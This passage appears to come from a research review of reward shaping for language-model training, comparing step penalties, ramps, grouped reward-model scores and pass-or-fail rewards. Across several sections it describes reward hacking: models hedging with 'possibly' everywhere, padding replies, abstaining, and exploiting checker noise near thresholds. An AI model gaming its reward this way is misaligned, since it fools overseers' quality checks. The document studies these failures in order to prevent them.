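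Unlike a model, taxpayers can read the tax schedule and often control their income precisely, so their incomes cluster in a sharp peak. A model learns about a threshold only from the rewards for its own answers, and its scores vary. At σ = 0.1, its scores should form a broad hump centred around 0.64, which would be easy to mistake for ordinary improvement.

No published training run seems to show outputs clustering at a reward threshold. The most direct evidence comes from Pham and colleagues, whose models' outputs did not cluster just under the limit on copied words. However, the run was short, and the method gives no separate reward for copying.

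Other published rewards contain steps where outputs could gather. Ji and colleagues penalise a repeated search if its word overlap with an earlier query exceeds 0.7, so a model could avoid the penalty by changing just enough words to bring the overlap to 0.69. *MR. Judge* (2025) trains a model to judge other models' answers, and gives it no reward for a response above a maximum length. With the best-performing limit, 1,024, the reward on validation questions rose as training continued. This suggests that the limit reduced the endless and repetitive responses it was meant to prevent, but it doesn't show whether the remaining responses ended up just below the limit.

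In *The Halt Vector*, a length penalty shortened the longest reasoning but not the median, which was 4,414 tokens, compared with 4,100 before training. Budgets set for each problem looked effective during training, but the finished models reasoned for as long as the control. The paper attributes these results to using a single reward for about 5,000 tokens, which gives the model little information about where it should have stopped. A penalty on the grounding score of a long answer has the same weakness, so a model's scores might fail to cluster at a threshold simply because the penalty doesn't identify which sentences determined the score.

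Researchers could test this directly with fairly few resources. They could train the same model with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6, plot the scores of individual answers before and after training, and check whether any hump moves with the threshold. People would also need to label some of the answers near the threshold to find out how many passed because of their evidence and how many because of the checker.

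## Are smooth penalties harder to exploit than steps?

A penalty that grows gradually avoids a sudden jump at a threshold, but researchers disagree about whether it makes the reward harder to exploit. Some hypothesize that steps are easier to exploit, because a small rise in the score at the threshold increases the reward a lot and improvement anywhere else doesn't change it. Others hypothesize that smooth penalties are easier to exploit, because every small rise in the measured score increases the reward, including rises that come from the checker's mistakes. Both hypotheses have experimental support, partly because the experiments changed different features of the reward.

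### Jumps, flat regions and noise

A step penalty jumps at a threshold and is flat on either side, so changes in the score that don't cross the threshold have no effect. Reinforcement learning can learn despite the jump because it compares the rewards of sampled answers and doesn't use the slope of the reward function. Because the answers vary, their average reward changes smoothly as the model is updated, even with a step penalty.

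Take the invented penalty of 0.3 for a grounding score below 0.5, and suppose again that scores vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.1. A short ramp could apply the full 0.3 up to a score of 0.4 and shrink it to zero at 0.6. A long ramp could shrink the penalty steadily from 0.3 at a score of 0 to zero at 0.5. The table shows how fast the average reward rises per unit of grounding:

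| Average score | Step at 0.5 | Ramp from 0.4 to 0.6 | Ramp from 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

The short ramp has no jump, but it behaves almost like the step. On average, it is equivalent to a step whose threshold is drawn at random between 0.4 and 0.6, and this randomness adds little to the variation already in the scores. The long ramp gives a badly grounded model a much stronger signal because it removes the flat region below the threshold.

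Scores can also gather at one point under a ramp. Suppose the full penalty is 0.4 and the model gets a style reward of 0.5 for each unit of grounding it gives up. On the short ramp, each unit of lost grounding then adds 2 to the penalty, so without noise, total reward is highest at a grounding score of exactly 0.6, where the penalty begins.

Flat regions help when the measure is noisy. Suppose four answers are equally well grounded, but the checker scores them 0.71, 0.72, 0.73 and 0.74. If the reward is the score itself, group normalisation turns these into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, and training makes any feature of the text that earned the extra hundredths more common. If all four scores fall within one band of a stepped penalty, the answers earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the difference.

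### Grouping scores that are nearly equal

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, found this problem in widely used reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer and usually produce a continuous score. In their example, which asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019, the reward model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic −1.3, Hsieh Su-wei −8.2 and Robert Farah −19.3, although all three won titles that year. It gave Jack Sock, who did not win, −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score.

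A reward model's discriminative ability is the share of pairs of unequal answers in which the better answer scores higher by more than a chosen tolerance. Its specificity is the share of pairs of equally good answers whose scores differ by no more than that tolerance. On the Wimbledon answers, with a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 83 percent and a specificity of 25 percent.

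Their theoretical case for discrete rewards starts from a simple model of the score:

score = s × u + d + η

Here u is the true quality, which takes whole-number levels, s is the score gap between neighbouring levels, d is a constant and η is the noise. If the noise is always smaller than s/2, a better answer always scores higher than a worse one, but two equally good answers almost never get the same score. With two quality levels, a threshold halfway between them fixes this by giving all good answers one reward and all bad answers another. A threshold in the middle of one level does much worse. If the noise is uniform, that threshold gives different rewards to half of the pairs of answers at that level.

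These conditions are easier to meet for a single sentence than for a whole answer. A sentence is either supported or not, so it has two levels. The share of supported sentences in a twenty-sentence answer has 21 levels, 0.05 apart, so the noise would have to stay below 0.025. Even for single claims, the commercial checkers that Hobbs and Hinson tested don't meet the condition, because they pass about a third of unsupported claims.

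In practice, nobody knows where the levels are, so Viswanathan and colleagues run the reward model four times on each answer, randomly switching off 2 percent of its internal units, to estimate how uncertain each score is. They group answers whose scores are probably within a set tolerance of each other, and reward each answer with the rank of its group. This lengthened training by about 15 percent. They used 13 handwritten prompts to choose the tolerance for each reward model (10 points for Skywork V1, 0.08 for ArmoRM).

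They tested the method on prompts with several correct answers and compared it with a single step at the median score. The table gives the average of discriminative ability and specificity, in percent:

| Reward model | Raw score | Step at the median | Grouped scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 70.8 | 64.0 | 74.9 |
| Skywork V2 | 71.7 | 63.7 | 73.2 |
| GRM | 69.2 | 62.9 | 80.6 |
| ArmoRM | 64.4 | 62.2 | 70.7 |

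Grouping did better than the raw score for all four reward models, while the step at the median did worse for all four. The median has no connection to quality, so the step often gives different scores to equally good answers and the same score to answers that differ in quality. Grouping raised GRM's specificity from 41.4 to 78.5 percent, but it also lowered its discriminative ability from 97.0 to 82.6 percent.

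Viswanathan and colleagues then ran a training experiment with a known flaw built into the reward. They trained reward models on pairs of answers in which 80 or 90 percent of the preferences favoured following an instruction correctly. The rest favoured answers with hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe" over equally correct answers without them. With the 80–20 mixture and raw scores, the language model first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it learned to hedge. Late in training, it put "possibly" into nearly every clause of its answer to a riddle. Grouped scores reduced the hedging and preserved the model's ability to follow instructions.

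Clipping the most extreme scores worked well with the 90–10 mixture but failed badly with the 80–20 one. Clipping makes the reward flat only at the extremes, so a model can still gain from small differences in the middle. Grouping is also limited, because it protects only against spurious gains smaller than its tolerance.

The last experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B with each of the four existing reward models, using two KL weights and three benchmarks, for a total of 24 comparisons. Grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in ten of them, and the paper reports no significant regressions in the other 14. With only three runs per setting, this is a lenient test. With Skywork V2 and the higher KL weight, the average on maths problems fell from 51.6 to 33.4 percent, but the paper didn't count this as a significant regression because the standard deviation was 28.3. One of the three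 runs had started answering the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question, a failure that also occurred with raw scores.

Grouping adds flat regions and jumps to the reward, but the boundaries are recalculated for each batch of answers, so the model has no fixed score at which to stop improving. These results are good evidence that ignoring small differences reduces reward hacking, but they don't test whether models exploit a fixed threshold such as 0.5.

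### Pass-or-fail rewards

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares continuous and pass-or-fail rewards more directly, in training a companion chatbot. A reward model estimated the probability that a reply was better than a reference reply. The continuous reward was that probability, and the discrete one depended only on whether the reply was better. With the continuous reward, longer replies scored higher, and the chatbot's replies grew longer regardless of quality. The discrete reward delayed this growth in length.

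Both versions used the same reward model, so this comparison isolates the shape of the reward better than most. A plausible explanation for the delay is that extra length adds no reward once a reply beats the reference. A losing reply can still win by getting longer, which would explain why the hacking was only delayed. The evidence is training curves for a single chatbot. Zhang and colleagues also argue that a pass-or-fail reward matches how people judge, since people find it easier to pick the better of two replies than to estimate a probability.

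*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) tests a binary reward for factual accuracy. A checker compares the whole response with passages from web pages collected for that prompt. The response earns 1 if the checker finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any, so one mistake lowers the reward as much as ten. The paper compares this with a continuous reward called VeriScore, which splits the response into claims and measures the share that the retrieved text supports.

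For Qwen3-8B, the binary reward lowered the share of incorrect claims in long answers from 76.2 to 45.8 percent, while the continuous reward lowered it to 51.7 percent. (The paper elsewhere gives 61.9 percent for the untrained model, presumably averaged over a different set of tests.) The two rewards differed more in their effect on general answer quality. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, the binary reward reduced the score by 1.4 percent and the continuous reward reduced it by 22.8 percent.

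Chen and colleagues attribute the binary reward's advantage to its lack of partial credit, which a model can earn by changing its style in ways that mislead the checker. However, the two rewards also count different things as errors. A claim that the retrieved pages never mention passes the binary check because nothing contradicts it, but it lowers a score based on support. One checker also received up to eight passages of 512 tokens for a whole response, while the other received four of 256 tokens for each claim. The jump from 0 to 1 is therefore only one of several differences between the two systems compared.

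The definition of an error may also explain why the binary reward did not make answers less informative. Chen and colleagues report nearly as many correct claims after training as before. By contrast, when Wang and colleagues rewarded only fully supported answers, their models wrote far fewer factual sentences. If only contradictions count as errors, a model can add sentences that the source doesn't cover without being penalized. This is a serious gap for grounding, because a model could invent a cause that the passage never mentions and go unpunished.

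The binary reward also gives a 1 to "I don't know", because that reply contradicts nothing. On short questions where the model could abstain, training with this reward reduced wrong answers from 60.6 to 27.6 percent, partly through more abstention. When the model had to guess, its accuracy stayed about the same as before training.

### Grading the sentences that pass

The clearest evidence for grading comes from an experiment that kept the threshold and changed only what happens above it. In the sentence-level reward that Pham and colleagues designed, a sentence earns credit only if it is original, says something new and has support. For a sentence that meets the other conditions, the credit depends on the checker's probability p that the passages support it:

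credit = max(0, 1 − ln p / ln κ)

With the cut-off κ at 0.5, the graded credit for any sentence above the cut-off is 1 + log₂ p. A sentence at 0.51 earns 0.03, one at 0.75 earns 0.58 and one at 0.9 earns 0.85. A pass-or-fail credit would give each of them 1. The graded credit removes the jump at the cut-off and the flat region above it, but leaves the flat region below.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with each version. The table gives the percentage of self-written sentences without support:

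| Credit | ASQA | RAGTruth | ClapNQ | ELI5 | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 4.0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Pass or fail | 4.6 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 4.4 |

The differences are small, but they all favour grading. The models wrote equally many supported sentences of their own under both versions, so the advantage of grading did not come from making them write less. They copied slightly less with the pass-or-fail credit (20.9 percent of words, against 22.2 percent with grading). The results on the five datasets come from the same trained models, so they aren't independent confirmations.

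Grading did not raise the error rate, which suggests that smooth scores don't mainly reward a checker's mistakes. A separate model that played no part in training judged the errors, and it was more likely to accept the sentences that the training checker was sure of. The checker's confidence above 0.5 is therefore evidently related to whether a sentence is supported, whereas the score differences between Djokovic and Farah are unrelated to correctness. Whether a designer should grade above a threshold depends on whether score differences there reflect correctness, which people can check before training by labelling sentences that pass narrowly and sentences that pass easily.

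### Partial credit when success is rare

Partial credit can also help a weak model that almost never earns a pass. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to search Wikipedia and answer questions that require several linked facts. They varied only the reward for the final answer:

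- 1 for an exact match with a reference answer, and 0 otherwise;
- the word overlap with the reference, from 0 to 1 (an F1 score);
- the same word overlap, with 0.1 for a well-formed answer that has no overlap at all.

They ran each version three times and measured the share of exact matches on seven sets of questions, using the best checkpoint within the first 180 steps:

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
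|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1% | 26.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% |
| Word overlap | 31.3% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 30.5% |
| Word overlap with a floor | 32.2% | 29.2% | 30.8% | 30.7% |

The exact-match reward came last in every run, even though the test counts exact matches. This is probably because it gives zero to every answer that isn't an exact match. At the start of training, the model answered about 5 percent of questions exactly right. If every question were equally hard, all five answers in a group would be wrong 77 percent of the time, and GRPO would learn nothing from those groups. Sampling 20 answers would reduce that to 36 percent, so larger groups might solve the same problem without changing the reward. Jayadas and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it or record how much rewards varied within groups.

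Unfinished attempts account for much of the difference. On questions that needed several facts, the model trained on exact matches failed to complete 22.8 percent of its attempts, compared with 12.7 percent for word overlap and 5.0 percent with the floor. An exact-match reward gives zero both to an attempt that runs out of space and to a finished one with a nearly correct answer, so it does little to encourage finishing.

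The advantage of partial credit might not last. In the third run, which continued to step 310, exact match reached 31.8 percent and overtook word overlap with a floor. Jayadas and colleagues also chose the best checkpoints using the same questions they report results on, which inflates all the results. They cite a study of models with at least 3 billion parameters in which plain word overlap did worse than exact match because the models stopped giving final answers.

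The floor raised the reward during training without raising the number of correct answers. In the third run, the highest training reward was 0.358 with the floor and 0.314 without it, but the highest rate of exact matches was 20.5 percent with the floor and 21.9 percent without it. The formula can also give a worse answer a higher reward. A 30-word reply that contains the correct one-word answer earns only its overlap score of about 0.06, while a well-formed reply with no correct words earns 0.1.

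### Ramps that treat long and short output differently

The best-known ramped penalty in language model training is on response length. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced a variant of GRPO, applies no length penalty up to 16,384 tokens and then increases it steadily to 1 at 20,480, where generation stops. The ramp is meant to avoid punishing sound reasoning abruptly for running slightly too long. It removes the jump in the penalty but keeps the flat region below 16,384 tokens, so the model has no reason to shorten a response already under that length.

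Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026), in *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, use ramps in both directions, with unequal penalties. Their model transcribes images of document pages, so the correct length is known from a reference transcription. The reward has 34 components, and a gate multiplies seven of them, which score the content. Apart from a separate reduction for repetition, the gate depends on two ratios. For an output of n characters and a reference of n*, the gate for long output uses n/(n* + 167):

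- 1 up to a ratio of 1.5;
- a steady fall from 1 to 0 between 1.5 and 4;
- 0 from 4 upwards.

The gate for short output uses (n + 250)/n*:

- 1 from a ratio of 0.6 upwards;
- a steady fall from 1 to 0.3 between 0.6 and 0.2;
- 0.3 below that.

The added characters stop small differences from mattering on short pages. Long output also incurs a separate penalty, which starts when the output exceeds the reference by 30 percent (or by 250 characters, if that is more) and increases steadily to 1. For a reference of 3,000 characters, the formulas give:

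| Characters written | Share of content credit kept | Separate penalty, before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 750 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 4,500 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 6,000 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 12,000 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 15,000 | 0 | 1 |

An output five times too long loses all its content credit, while one that is a tenth of the right length keeps 30 percent of its credit. This difference makes sense because a short transcription already scores badly for the text it leaves out, whereas extra text can go unpenalized under one of the content scores, which checks only whether the right material is present.

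Rangapur and colleagues decided against a separate penalty for short output because it could make an empty page score higher than half a page. A gate that multiplies the content scores avoids this within those scores, since half a page with some correct text keeps a positive score and an empty page has no content credit. Subtracting a penalty can push the half page below zero, and whether it still outranks an empty page then depends on how the other components score a blank. The gate's floor of 0.3 also preserves a reason to write the first few correct lines, because if the gate fell to zero, a tenth of a page would earn no more content credit than an empty one.

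They found similar faults by testing each component on constructed outputs before training. Components with nothing to compare had returned a middle score, which gave an empty output a quarter of the total. A check on reading order passed an empty page because it had no text to be out of order. They also require two conditions before penalising an unfinished table, because a penalty for unclosed tables alone would score leaving the table out above starting it. These faults are in how the reward ranks outputs, and smoothing the penalties would not have removed them.

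The ramps have weaker support than the graded sentence credit because the model's high benchmark scores also depend on its training data and all the other reward components, so they don't isolate the ramps' contribution. The design also keeps some steps. Rangapur and colleagues grade a component when a partly correct output deserves partial credit, but use pass or fail for whether the output contains a readable table. They also apply a separate flat penalty to output that is longer than 20,000 characters and mostly repetitive, where degrees of failure hardly matter.
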